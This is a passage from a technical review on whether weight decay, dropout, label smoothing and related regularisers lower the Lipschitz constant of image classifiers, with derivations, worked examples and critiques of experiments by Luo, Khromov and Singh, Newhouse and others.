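with $\mu$ and $\kappa$ now summed over the layers. The initial weights fix $K(0)$. Under a common random initialisation, a large square layer starts with a norm of about $2\sqrt2$, so five such layers already have a product of 181 before training begins.

Luo and colleagues estimate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the gradients of the 256 images in a single batch. The largest layer in their convolutional network has about 524,000 weights, so $\Sigma$ would have some 275 billion entries, but the estimate can be rebuilt from 256 vectors. The model assumes that the noise is normally distributed and unrelated across layers, and that small discrete steps behave like continuous motion. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the noise may not be normally distributed when batches are small, and that the errors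 from treating steps as continuous may build up over long runs.

In the model, noise is a source of growth. One of their experiments seems to conflict with this, but it is not evidence that noise itself smooths a network. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST, multiplying the gradient by $\sqrt\rho$ and adding artificial noise multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The product fell steadily as $\rho$ decreased and the share of noise rose. It also fell when the added noise was zero. In that version the steps are smaller, so the weights have moved less after the same amount of training.

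### The run that did not level off

Luo and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without any regulariser for 344,370 steps (1,766 epochs) to see what happens after a network has fitted its data. At the end, it classified 99.996% of the training images correctly but only 68.5% of the test images. Its test loss was 2.22, hardly better than the 2.30 from giving all ten classes equal probability, so it must have made many of its mistakes with very high confidence.

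The product was still rising when training stopped. The drift had the largest effect throughout, and the upward effect of the noise was typically about a tenth as large. The noise's effect grew quickly at first, fluctuated until the network began to overfit, declined, and then settled near a constant value. Because it was always upward, it added up over hundreds of thousands of steps.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the product grows without limit, arguing that the drift vanishes as the loss approaches zero while the push stays positive. The run supports continued growth over the period they observed, but the argument for unlimited growth has a gap. When the loss at every image approaches zero, the gradients of the individual images normally shrink, and so does the noise. A push that is always positive can still have a finite total effect if it fades fast enough. The formula for $\kappa$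 also shows that, for a fixed amount of noise, the relative push weakens as the layer's norms grow. The training loss was still about 0.01 at the end of the run, so the network had not reached the limit described in the argument.

### Five methods on one network

The same study includes a rare experiment that tests all five methods on a single network. The network has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 128 channels, followed by two fully connected layers, and about 620,000 weights. Luo and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using SGD without momentum (a running average of past gradients that speeds up training), with a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 256. Training lasted 200 epochs, or 39,000 steps, although one caption gives 30,000. They also tested batch normalisation and an automatic scheme for distorting the training images. The results for dropout, weight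 decay and adversarial training cover CIFAR-10 only.

| Method | Setting | How it enters the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | $\lambda = 0.001$ | Subtracts $\lambda$ from the drift of every layer |
| Dropout | 0.2 after the second and third convolutions, 0.3 before the last layer | Adds noise from the random masks and changes the average gradient |
| Mixup | $\alpha = 0.4$ | Takes the gradient at blended images with blended labels |
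| Label smoothing | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Reverses the pull on the correct logit once its probability passes the smoothed target |
| Adversarial training | FGSM, radius 0.03 | Takes the gradient at altered images |

The experiment tested the model, so it gives limited evidence about the methods. Luo and colleagues recorded the gradient of each image during training, put these gradients into their formulas and compared the predicted product with the one they measured. The two agreed closely under every configuration, which is good evidence that the formulas correctly convert gradients into changes of the layer norms. The formulas did not forecast the effect of dropout or mixup, because the recorded gradients already included it. Luo and colleagues present the results as curves, without a table of final values, and do not rank the methods.

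A ranking from these runs would be of little use for predicting what happens in normal practice, as the weight-decay setting shows. With a learning rate of 0.001 and $\lambda = 0.001$, each step directly shrinks the weights by one part in a million. Over 39,000 steps, this shrinkage reduces each layer's norm by just under 4% and the product of the five norms by about 18%. The ResNet50 of Khromov and Singh used a smaller $\lambda$ but a learning rate of 0.1. In its first 30 epochs, the same effect would have cut every layer's norm to less than a quarter of its starting value, even without momentum, if the gradients of the loss had not counteracted it. Weight decay could therefore appear almost useless in the first setting and important in the second.

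The measure is also open to doubt. The bound multiplies the spectral norms of the five layers that carry weights but leaves out batch normalisation, so it is not an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network in the configuration that uses batch normalisation. In that configuration, the batch normalisation layer also keeps using the current batch's statistics after training. For the convolutions, Luo and colleagues refer to the largest singular value of a "parameter matrix" without saying whether this is the full convolution or the reshaped kernel. If it is the reshaped kernel, the product could be too small by a factor of up to 18 (3 for each of the first two convolutions, multiplied by 2 for the third, which has a stride of 2). The error may differ between methods because it depends on the patterns the filters have learned.

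Luo and colleagues also did not measure robust accuracy, certified radii or calibration in these runs, so even a clear ordering of the curves would not show whether the networks with smaller products were harder to attack or better calibrated.

### What other comparisons measure

Earlier work on training methods uses several different quantities. Yoshida and Miyato (2017) proposed a penalty on the spectral norms of the layers, and Luo and colleagues list this among the earlier papers that noticed that the product of these norms grows near convergence. Gouk and colleagues limit the norm of each layer directly. Both approaches control the factors of the upper bound, as weight decay does more crudely. Dherin and colleagues (2022) studied how different forms of regularisation affect geometric complexity, which Khromov and Singh treat as equivalent to the average Jacobian norm.

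These measures can disagree even when computed correctly. In Khromov and Singh's baseline runs, the average Jacobian norm and the sampled maximum rose at almost the same rate, with exponents of 0.44 and 0.46 on MNIST1D and 0.48 and 0.49 for ResNet50. The average therefore indicated fairly well how the maximum changed, but not how large it was. The product indicated this change fairly well in the small network, where its exponent was 0.59, but very poorly in ResNet50, where its exponent was 7.32.

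If a training method acts mainly on the region around the training images, as mixup and adversarial training do, the average and the maximum could stop changing together. Weight decay acts on the weights regardless of where the images lie, and could lower the product of the layer norms by shrinking directions that real images hardly activate. A fall in geometric complexity under one method and a fall in the layer norms under another are therefore different findings.

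## Does weight decay lower the Lipschitz constant?

Two studies, one on a small fully connected network and one on a convolutional ResNet20, found that stronger weight decay gave a lower Lipschitz constant. The usual explanation is that smaller weights make each layer stretch its input less. In plain networks, this lowers an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but the explanation fails for convolutions followed by batch normalisation, which make up most of a modern image classifier. Even in a plain network, some or all of the decrease may come from smaller logits.

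### From small weights to a smaller bound

Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. For one layer with matrix $W_k$, this sum is the square of the Frobenius norm $\|W_k\|_F$, and it also equals the sum of the squared singular values. The spectral norm is the largest singular value alone, so it never exceeds the Frobenius norm. Let $S$ be the sum of the squared weights over all $m$ layers. The geometric mean of non-negative numbers is never larger than their arithmetic mean, and applying this to the squared Frobenius norms gives

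$$L \;\le\; \prod_{k=1}^m \|W_k\|_2 \;\le\; \prod_{k=1}^m \|W_k\|_F \;\le\; \left(\frac{S}{m}\right)^{m/2}.$$

With five layers and $S=100$, the last bound is $20^{2.5}$, or about 1,789. If weight decay cuts $S$ to 50, the bound falls by a factor of $2^{2.5}$, about 5.7, to $10^{2.5}$, or about 316. With twenty layers, halving $S$ would lower the bound by a factor of 1,024.

In a convolutional layer, the penalty counts each kernel weight once, so it limits only the norm of the reshaped kernel. Each layer with a $k$ by $k$ kernel therefore multiplies the bound by an extra factor of up to $k$. These factors don't depend on the weights, so halving $S$ still divides the bound by 5.7.

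Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, give a shorter version of this argument that stops at the product of the layer norms. They conclude that weight decay minimises the upper bound on the constant. But the last bound in the full argument can fall a long way without any change in the network's function. In a ReLU network with no biases, dividing one layer's weights by 4 and multiplying the next layer's by 4 leaves every output unchanged. If two layers have a single weight each, 4 and 1/4, the sum of squares $S$ is about 16 and the last bound is about 8. Rescaling the weights to 1 and 1 lowers $S$ to 2 and the bound to 1.

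Weight decay therefore favours layers with similar norms. *The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks* (2019) points out that restricting every layer separately excludes networks in which a small norm in one layer offsets a large norm in another, even when the product of the norms is acceptable.

Shrinking all the weights by the same factor lowers the constant but does not improve robustness. In a five-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by $1/\sqrt2$ halves $S$ and divides every logit by $2^{2.5}$, so the true constant falls by exactly the factor of 5.7 above. $M/L$ stays the same, as it does under any rescaling of the logits.

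Weight decay improves $M/L$ only if it reduces the Lipschitz constant by a larger factor than the margins. One way it can do this is by removing what is left of the random initial weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer is a combination of the training images, so gradient descent never changes the part of that layer that responds only to directions absent from every training image. This part doesn't affect the margins on the training images, but it can raise the Lipschitz constant. Weight decay shrinks it at every step, and the gradient of the loss doesn't restore it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda=10^{-4}$, about 37% of it remains after 100,000 steps of plain SGD. Random crops of natural images may leave few directions entirely absent from the training data, which would limit this effect.

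### The largest singular value gets no special treatment

The spectral norm depends only on the largest singular value, but weight decay acts on all of them. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, write the decay part of a training step as

$$U\Sigma V^\top \;\mapsto\; U\,(1-\eta\lambda)\,\Sigma\, V^\top ,$$

where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values and $U$ and $V$ hold the corresponding directions. Every singular value shrinks by the same percentage.

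The weight decay penalty is the same for a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 10 as for one with a hundred singular values of 1, because the squared weights add up to 100 in both, although their spectral norms are 10 and 1. If a matrix has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, its squared weights add up to 200, and removing the small singular values halves the penalty without changing the spectral norm. A halved sum of squares in a trained network therefore doesn't show that the spectral norms of its layers have fallen.

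Newhouse and colleagues designed an alternative to weight decay, the spectral soft cap, that acts mainly on large singular values. It maps each singular value $\sigma$ to $x=\sigma-\alpha\sigma^3$, then maps $x$ to $x+\alpha x^3$. With $\alpha=0.1$, this lowers a singular value of 1 by 2.7% and a singular value of 0.1 by only 0.0003%. Weight decay would shrink both by the same percentage, weakening directions that don't contribute to the spectral norm.

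### When weight decay sets a limit

The optimiser determines whether weight decay can guarantee a limit on the layer norms. Muon, an optimiser from 2024, adjusts each update so that its singular values are all about equal. In the version that Newhouse and colleagues use, the spectral norm of an update is at most the learning rate $\eta$. One step with weight decay therefore gives

$$\|W_{\text{new}}\|_2 \le (1-\eta\lambda)\,\|W\|_2 + \eta .$$

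If $\|W\|_2$ is $1/\lambda$, the right-hand side is also $1/\lambda$. A layer whose norm starts below this value can never rise above it, so $\lambda=0.1$ guarantees that its norm stays at or below 10. Newhouse and colleagues credit an earlier 2025 paper by Pethick and colleagues with the same observation.

AdamW, a version of Adam that applies the decay directly to the weights, gives no such guarantee. It rescales each weight's update separately, which does not control the spectral norm of the whole update. For example, a 256 by 256 update whose entries all equal $\eta$ has spectral norm $256\eta$. Plain SGD, the usual optimiser for convolutional classifiers, has no fixed limit either. If the gradient's spectral norm never exceeded some number $B$, the same reasoning would give a limit of $B/\lambda$. With $\lambda=10^{-4}$, that is $10{,}000B$, which is far too large to be useful.

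Newhouse and colleagues trained 1,600 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers and weight constraints. They measured the product of the layer norms, which is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. With weight decay, Muon reached a lower validation loss and a smaller upper bound than AdamW. Among the Muon runs, the soft cap and two other methods that limit the spectral norm directly gave the best trade-off between bound and loss. They came within one percentage point of the accuracy of weight decay, with smaller bounds.

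Newhouse and colleagues then attacked two networks that both classified about 45% of unaltered images correctly. The network trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. These bounds use a norm that divides each vector's length by the square root of its number of entries. For 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, the equivalent L2 bounds are about 0.87 and 435. On 2,000 test images, the first network stayed more accurate as the L2 size of the attack increased. Its average probability for the correct class started lower than the second network's but declined slowly, while the second network's dropped sharply.

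This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay, because the networks differ in both optimiser and constraint. But the attack curves show that a network trained with weight decay can still have a very large Lipschitz bound and be easier to attack than another network of equal accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues give the results only as plots. The 45% accuracy is also far below what convolutional networks reach on CIFAR-10, so the difference may not be the same size in those networks.

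### A sweep on MNIST

Abuduweili and Liu varied only the strength of weight decay. All their networks are fully connected, and they used MNIST for the experiments on trained networks. They report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which they could prove that the prediction stays correct under any change of L2 size up to 1. The proofs use interval bound propagation, which computes a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer.

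| $\lambda$ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 58.3% | 102.6 |
| 0.0001 | 96.4% | 59.4% | 100.9 |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 67.5% | 87.0 |
| 0.01 | 94.0% | 84.1% | 40.1 |

At $\lambda = 0.0001$, the constant is less than 2% lower than without decay. At 0.01, it is 61% lower, certified accuracy is almost 26 points higher, and ordinary accuracy is 2.5 points lower. The values of $\lambda$ may not match those in other studies, because Abuduweili and Liu's formula penalises the norm of the weights rather than its square. They don't say which network they used, but the first row almost exactly matches the results for their four-layer network with 128 units per layer.

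Rescaling the logits alone would not have changed certified accuracy, so weight decay must have done more than that. However, the smaller constant may not have produced the gain. With $L=102.6$, the certified-radius formula needs a margin above 145 to certify a radius of 1. The proofs therefore relied on the interval method, which ignores cancellation between weights. If weight decay removed many small weights whose effects nearly cancelled, it could have made more images provable without moving the nearest adversarial examples.

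Weight decay lowered the constant in Abduweili and Liu's sweep, but the constant alone doesn't explain which of their networks were easiest to certify. When they started the four-layer network from smaller random weights instead of changing the decay, the constant fell only from 102.5 to 99.7, but certified accuracy rose from 58.3% to 72.0%. This network had both a higher constant and a higher certified accuracy than the one with $\lambda=0.001$. A two-layer network with 128 units per layer and a constant of 76.0 had a certified accuracy of 86.4%, above the 84.1% of the strongly decayed network, which had a constant of 40.1.

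### Why batch normalisation breaks the argument

Folding the two layers together showed that batch normalisation cancels any rescaling of the convolution before it, so scaling down the kernels does not change the function. For these layers, the inequalities above still bound the product of the raw kernel norms, but this product no longer bounds the network's Lipschitz constant.

Weight decay can still change the result of training, because it changes how far each step turns the weights. This was van Laarhoven's argument in 2017. Let $w$ be the weights of a convolution followed by batch normalisation, written as a single vector. The loss is the same at $w$ and at $cw$, and two facts follow. The gradient is perpendicular to $w$, because moving along $w$ only rescales it. And doubling $w$ halves the gradient, because the same change in direction now requires a step twice as long. If $g$ is the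 length the gradient would have at $\|w\|=1$, its actual length is $g/\|w\|$. An SGD step with learning rate $\eta$ then turns the weights through an angle of about

$$\frac{\eta\, g}{\|w\|^2} .$$

The quantity $\eta/\|w\|^2$ is the effective learning rate. Without weight decay, every step is perpendicular to $w$ and so makes it longer. The effective learning rate therefore falls throughout training, even if $\eta$ stays fixed. With weight decay, the weights approach a length at which the growth from the gradient and the shrinkage from the decay cancel. Per step, the gradient adds $\eta^2g^2/\|w\|^2$ to $\|w\|^2$, and the decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2$. Setting these equal gives

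$$\frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2} = \frac{\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}}{g} .$$

Quadrupling $\lambda$ therefore doubles the effective learning rate. The calculation assumes that $g$ is constant and that training lasts long enough to reach the balance, so it is only approximate for a real run.

This doesn't imply that the Lipschitz constant falls. In the model of Luo and colleagues, a higher learning rate strengthens the upward push from gradient noise, but their model describes layer norms that matter directly, and here the raw norms do not. Khromov and Singh leave the effect of large learning rates on the effective Lipschitz constant to future work.

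In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) compared SGD, Adam and K-FAC (an optimiser that uses an estimate of the loss's curvature) on a variety of architectures. They attribute the benefit of weight decay to a higher effective learning rate, an approximate penalty on the norm of the input-output Jacobian, or weaker damping in second-order optimisation, depending on the optimiser and architecture. Only the Jacobian penalty directly concerns input sensitivity. They found it only for some combinations of optimiser and architecture, so a benefit from weight decay in one network is not evidence that the decay made that network smoother.

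### Exponential growth with layer norms of 1

In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (ICML 2026), Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of a normalised network can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix is orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths, so each weight matrix has a spectral norm of exactly 1. The raw weights can therefore be a poor indicator of a normalised network's Lipschitz constant. The theorem assumes linear activations, and the paper extends it to ReLU networks.

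A network with two channels illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that the channels, $a$ and $b$, have equal length over the batch and are almost identical. Rotating the pair by 30 degrees, an orthogonal step, gives

$$0.866\,a + 0.5\,b \quad\text{and}\quad -0.5\,a + 0.866\,b .$$

Because $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, the first new channel is about 1.366 times as long as $a$ and the second only 0.366 times as long. Normalisation divides each channel by its own factor to restore its length. This leaves the part the channels share unchanged, but the small difference between them doubles. Ten such layers multiply the difference by 1,024, as long as it remains small.

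Soleymani and colleagues measure the constant for a whole batch, normalised with that batch's own statistics. A trained classifier uses stored statistics, so their theorem doesn't apply to it directly. In the example, though, storing the statistics would fix the divisors at 1.366 and 0.366, and the doubling would continue. The ten-layer network would then have a constant of at least 1,024 for single inputs, even though its weight norms are 1. The spectral-norm product reflects this growth if it includes the normalisation layers.

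The theorem shows that such weights exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. Soleymani and colleagues ran experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10. They treated each input as a matrix and compared noise that adds new directions to it with noise of the same level that stays within its existing directions. Noise that added new directions reduced accuracy, confidence and margins much more, as their theory predicts. These results support the mechanism in the networks they trained, but they didn't measure how the Lipschitz constant depends on weight decay.

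### The ResNet20 sweep

The most direct evidence for convolutional classifiers comes from Khromov and Singh. They trained ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10 without dropout for 500 epochs at each of eight weight decay settings: 0, 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003, 0.0004, 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0025. The sampled Jacobian maximum fell as weight decay increased, with a little noise. They plot the result but don't tabulate the values, and their text mistakenly refers to the next plot, which compares correctly and incorrectly classified images.

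Khromov and Singh found that the Jacobian norms of ResNets on CIFAR-10 are fairly low for most images and much higher for a few. A change at a single extreme image can therefore move the sampled maximum, so some noise is to be expected.

The inequality between layer norms and squared weights can't explain the fall, because batch normalisation cancels the scale of the convolutions. The final linear layer has no normalisation after it, so weight decay can shrink that layer and all the logits, which lowers the sampled maximum without changing $M/L$. The learned multipliers $\gamma_i$ in the normalisation layers can also shrink if the penalty includes them. Where they scale a block's output before the network adds the block's input back, smaller multipliers change the function by reducing the block's contribution.

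The effective learning rate also varied across the sweep. By the formula above, it would be five times as high at $\lambda = 0.0025$ as at $\lambda = 0.0001$, so the networks may have reached quite different solutions.

Khromov and Singh were testing whether the sampled maximum responds to regularisation as expected, and its fall shows that it does. To find out whether weight decay made the network harder to attack, they would also have needed the margins. If the sampled maximum fell faster than the typical margin, that would suggest the network had really become smoother, whereas an equal fall in both would suggest that the logits had only become smaller.

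## Does dropout lower the Lipschitz constant?

For a linear model, the effect of dropout has an exact formula, and dropout can either lower the Lipschitz constant or raise it. Let the model be $f(x)=\sum_j w_jx_j$, so its constant is $\|w\|_2$, and train it with squared error. Apply dropout with probability $p$ to the inputs. In the convention now usual, it divides the remaining inputs by $1-p$ during training, so the weights need no correction afterwards. The altered input $\tilde x_j$ then has mean $x_j$ and variance $x_j^2\,p/(1-p)$. The inputs drop out independently, so their variances add, and the expected loss is

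$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y-\textstyle\sum_j w_j\tilde x_j\big)^2\Big] = \big(y-\textstyle\sum_j w_jx_j\big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2 .$$

The last term penalizes the weights. Suppose there are two features, both equal to 1, with a target of 1 and $p=0.5$. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the target exactly, but the penalty depends on the pair.

| Weights | Output | Squared error | Penalty | Lipschitz constant | Output ÷ constant |
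|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1.41 |

The weights (1/3, 1/3) minimise the expected loss and have less than half the Lipschitz constant of (1, 0). Spreading the weight evenly over the two features lowers the constant from 1 to 0.71 without changing the output. Shrinking both weights by a third then lowers it to 0.47, but also shrinks the output by a third. Only the spreading improves the ratio of output to constant, which corresponds to $M/L$ here. Gradient descent from zero weights would reach (1/2, 1/2) without dropout, and compared with that solution, dropout only shrinks the weights.

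### When dropout raises the constant

When the second feature falls from 1 to 0.1, the smallest weights that fit the target exactly are (0.990, 0.099), with a constant of 0.995. The dropout optimum is (0.33, 3.33), with a constant of 3.35. Dropout more than triples the constant, even though it lowers the output from 1 to 0.67.

Dropout can make a model very sensitive to weak features because its penalty depends on each feature's contribution $w_jx_j$, not on its weight alone. For a given output, the penalty is lowest when all the features contribute equally, and a weak feature needs a large weight to contribute as much as a strong one.

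Over the training set, the penalty on $w_j^2$ is proportional to the average of $x_j^2$. If a feature is zero in every training example, its weight therefore has no penalty and keeps its random initial value. Weight decay would shrink that weight at every step.

### The penalty in a deep network

Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, extended the calculation to deep networks. Let $h$ be the output of a hidden layer to which dropout applies. Dropout disturbs each $h_j$ by a random amount with mean zero, so the first-order change in the loss averages out. The second-order change gives approximately

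$$\frac{p}{2(1-p)}\sum_j h_j^2\,\big(J_h^{\top} H J_h\big)_{jj} ,$$

where $J_h$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to $h$ and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. With dropout in several layers, the penalties add. The formula leaves out a term that contains the second derivatives of the network itself, but in a ReLU network this term is zero away from the kinks. For a linear model with squared error, the formula gives back the exact penalty.

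$J_h$ contains derivatives with respect to the hidden layer, not the image. By the chain rule, the full Jacobian is $J_h$ multiplied by the derivatives of $h$ with respect to the image, which the penalty doesn't include. Dropout just before the last layer therefore doesn't directly limit how much the convolutions stretch their inputs. Dropping pixels would penalise the derivatives with respect to the image, except at pixels whose value is zero, such as the black background of an MNIST digit.

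Training minimises the average of this penalty over the images. Like the average Jacobian norm, this average reflects typical sensitivity and does not bound the worst case. If the derivatives at one of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images are 100 times as large as at the others, all else being equal, that image raises the average penalty by only 20%.

The factor $H$ further weakens the link to the Lipschitz constant. With cross-entropy, $H$ is the same matrix that softmax contributes to the Jacobian of the probabilities, so the penalty almost vanishes where the network is nearly certain. If all the logits of a two-class network double, the penalty becomes 3.3 times as large at an image whose margin was 0.5, but about 37 times smaller at an image whose margin was 5. The shrinkage in the linear example needn't carry over to a classifier, because larger logits can reduce the penalty at images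 that the network already classifies with confidence.

This conclusion depends on an approximation for small disturbances, and dropping half the units is not a small disturbance. The exact loss does limit the growth of the logits if some choice of dropped units makes the network misclassify a training image. The loss for that choice eventually grows in proportion to the logits, so increasing them without limit would eventually raise the average loss.

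Wei and colleagues tested the weighting by $H$ in a language model trained on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. With their penalty alone, the model reached a perplexity of 84.5 (lower is better). When they replaced $H$ with the identity matrix, so that the penalty treated all outputs alike, the best result was 108.8, only slightly better than the 112.0 from a tuned penalty on squared weights. In that model, uniformly reducing the sensitivity of the outputs did not reproduce the benefit of dropout. Whether the same holds for image classifiers is an open question.

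Dropout also makes each training step noisier. Wei and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging the gradient over several random choices of dropped units, which leaves the expected loss unchanged. Performance got worse on two small text datasets but recovered when they added suitable noise back. With a larger model and a much larger dataset, the noise made no noticeable difference. In Luo and colleagues' model of layer norms, extra gradient noise increases the norms, so dropout's noise may counteract its penalty.

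### Must the layer norms fall?

Dropout can change the weights greatly without lowering the spectral-norm product much. For example, suppose a network has one input, equal to 1, a target of 1 and 100 hidden ReLU units, with dropout at $p=0.5$ applied to the hidden units. If only one hidden unit has nonzero weights, and its incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, then the product and the dropout penalty are also 1. If all 100 units have an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.01, the first layer has norm 10 and the second has norm 0.1. The product and the true Lipschitz constant are still 1, but the penalty is only 0.01. At the exact optimum, the outgoing weights and the Lipschitz constant are both 1% smaller.

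In the linear example, spreading the weight over different input features lowered the Lipschitz constant. Spreading it over copies of the same hidden unit does not, so a network can become much less sensitive to dropout while remaining about as sensitive to its input.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks move in this direction. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, found that with dropout, the incoming weights of hidden units tend to line up along a few isolated directions. A layer of 256 units whose incoming weight vectors have length 1 has a spectral norm of 1 if the vectors are at right angles to one another, and 16 if they all point the same way. This alignment therefore raises the norm unless the weights also shrink. Zhang and Xu also found that dropout leads to flatter minima, but flatness describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, not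 how sensitive the network is to changes in the image.

### A bound that assumes steady training

*What training reveals about neural network complexity* (Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka, 2021) bounds the global Lipschitz constant of a network trained with dropout. The proof starts from the first layer, which computes $W_1x+b_1$. Changing the input $x$ by $\Delta$ has the same effect on the rest of the network as changing the bias $b_1$ by $W_1\Delta$. The size of the update to $b_1$ from a training example, divided by the learning rate and by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, therefore indicates how steep the network is at that example. Loukas and colleagues call a network steady if this quantity stays below $\varphi$ late in training. If the spectral norm of $W_1$ is also at most $\beta$, the local Lipschitz constant at the training examples is at most about $\beta\varphi$.

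Away from the training examples, other combinations of neurons may be active, with other slopes. Dropout helps the proof here because it switches neurons off at random, so the bias updates also carry information about parts of the network. For a two-class network with $N$ neurons and dropout of 1/2, the bound is, apart from correction factors,

$$L \le \frac{\beta\,\varphi\,\ln N}{4\,\mu(1-\mu)\,a} ,$$

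where the predicted probabilities at the training examples stay between $\mu$ and $1-\mu$, and $a$ is the lowest frequency with which any neuron is active. With $\beta=1$, $\mu=0.01$, $a=0.1$ and 1,000 neurons, this is about $1{,}700\varphi$, compared with $\varphi$ at the training examples. Unlike the spectral-norm product, the bound doesn't grow exponentially with depth.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Every pathway through the network that any input activates must also be active for some training example, and the activation patterns at the training examples must have stopped changing. Loukas and colleagues also choose which neurons to drop after the forward pass, whereas ordinary dropout removes them during it. Most importantly, the theorem assumes steadiness rather than deriving it from dropout. It doesn't compare networks trained with and without dropout, so it gives no reason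 to expect dropout to lower the constant. The main experiments vary the difficulty of the task, not the dropout rate.

### The training network and the test network

A network with dropout switched on computes a different function from the complete network used at test time, and its Lipschitz constant may be higher. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) proves that dropout with a fixed choice of dropped units can stretch distances by up to $1/(1-p)$, because it scales up the values it keeps. With ten dropout layers and $p=0.4$, this multiplies the upper bound by 165. At test time dropout is off, so the factor is 1.

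In the linear example with weights (1/3, 1/3), the test-time constant is 0.47. During training, it is 0.94 when both features remain, 0.67 when one does and 0 when neither does, for an average of 0.57. The penalty of Wei and colleagues contains derivatives of the complete network, and the bound of Loukas and colleagues also applies to that network.

### What the measurements show

Direct evidence for convolutional classifiers comes from two small experiments. One of them, by Luo and colleagues, tests five methods but gives only curves of a bound on the Lipschitz constant. In their 2026 review, they write that only a few studies have begun to explore how Lipschitz continuity changes during training.

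The more informative experiment is by Khromov and Singh, who trained the ResNet20 from their weight-decay sweep with dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4. They put a dropout layer before each residual block and before the last linear layer. Every network had a weight decay of $10^{-4}$. The sampled Jacobian maximum fell as the dropout rate rose. They plot this result without tabulating the values, and their description of the experiment doesn't mention repeated runs.

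The description also leaves out whether dropout was off when they computed the Jacobians. Leaving it on probably doesn't explain the fall. In a linear model, it can only raise the average norm, so it would be more likely to hide a decrease than to create one.

Penalizing average sensitivity doesn't necessarily lower the maximum. It might if the images where the network is steepest were also the ones with the least certain predictions, because the factor $H$ gives those images more weight. Khromov and Singh measured a similar relationship in the ResNet20 without dropout. Misclassified images had high Jacobian norms more often than correctly classified ones, but the correlation between loss and norm over all images was only 0.03.

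One simpler explanation is that the logits may have grown less with dropout over the same 500 epochs. Khromov and Singh don't report the margins needed to check this, either here or for the weight-decay sweep.

Batch normalisation could also lower the measured constant without any change in the weights. Consider one output of a convolution that directly follows a dropout layer, and let $w_j$ be its weights and $x_j$ its inputs. Its variance during training is

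$$v_{\text{train}} = v_{\text{test}} + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2] ,$$

where $v_{\text{test}}$ is the variance of the same output with dropout off. The extra term is the linear dropout penalty again, averaged over the data. (If dropout removes whole channels at once, the term has a different form but still can't be negative.) The normalisation layer stores the larger variance and goes on dividing by its square root at test time. With $p=0.4$ and uncorrelated inputs of mean zero, the stored variance is 1.67 times the test-time variance, which makes the slope of the normalised layer 23% smaller than it would be with matching statistics. Recomputing the stored statistics with dropout off, before taking the Jacobians, would show how much of the fall in ResNet20 comes from this mismatch.

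## Does label smoothing make the network smoother or only rescale its outputs?

Label smoothing removes one cause of growth in the Lipschitz constant. Plain cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others widens, whereas the smoothed loss is lowest at a finite gap. Two studies found smaller Jacobian norms in convolutional networks trained with smoothing, but shrinking the logits alone would have produced much the same results.

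### A finite target for the logits

With smoothed targets, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p(k)-q'(k)$, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets. The target is $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$ for the correct class and $\varepsilon/K$ for each of the others. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities is $e$ to the power of the difference between their logits. At the optimum, the correct logit therefore leads every other logit by

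$$M^* = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K}{\varepsilon/K} = \ln\!\left(1+\frac{K(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

With ten classes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the gap is $\ln 91$, or about 4.51. With ImageNet's thousand classes and the same $\varepsilon$, it is 9.11. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 with ten classes lowers the gap to 2.40.

If all the wrong logits are equal and the correct one leads them by $m$, the smoothed loss for ten classes and $\varepsilon=0.1$ is

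$$\ell(m) = \ln\!\left(1+9e^{-m}\right) + 0.09\,m .$$

The first term is plain cross-entropy, which falls from 0.094 at $m=4.51$ to 0.0004 at $m=10$. With the second term, which smoothing adds, the total instead rises from 0.50 to 0.90 over the same range. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) likewise describes the two terms as restraining each other, which keeps the logits in a range set by the smoothing strength.

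The finite gap also fixes the floor that the margins put under the Lipschitz constant, $\sqrt2\,M/d$ for two images of different classes at a distance $d$. With both margins at 4.51,

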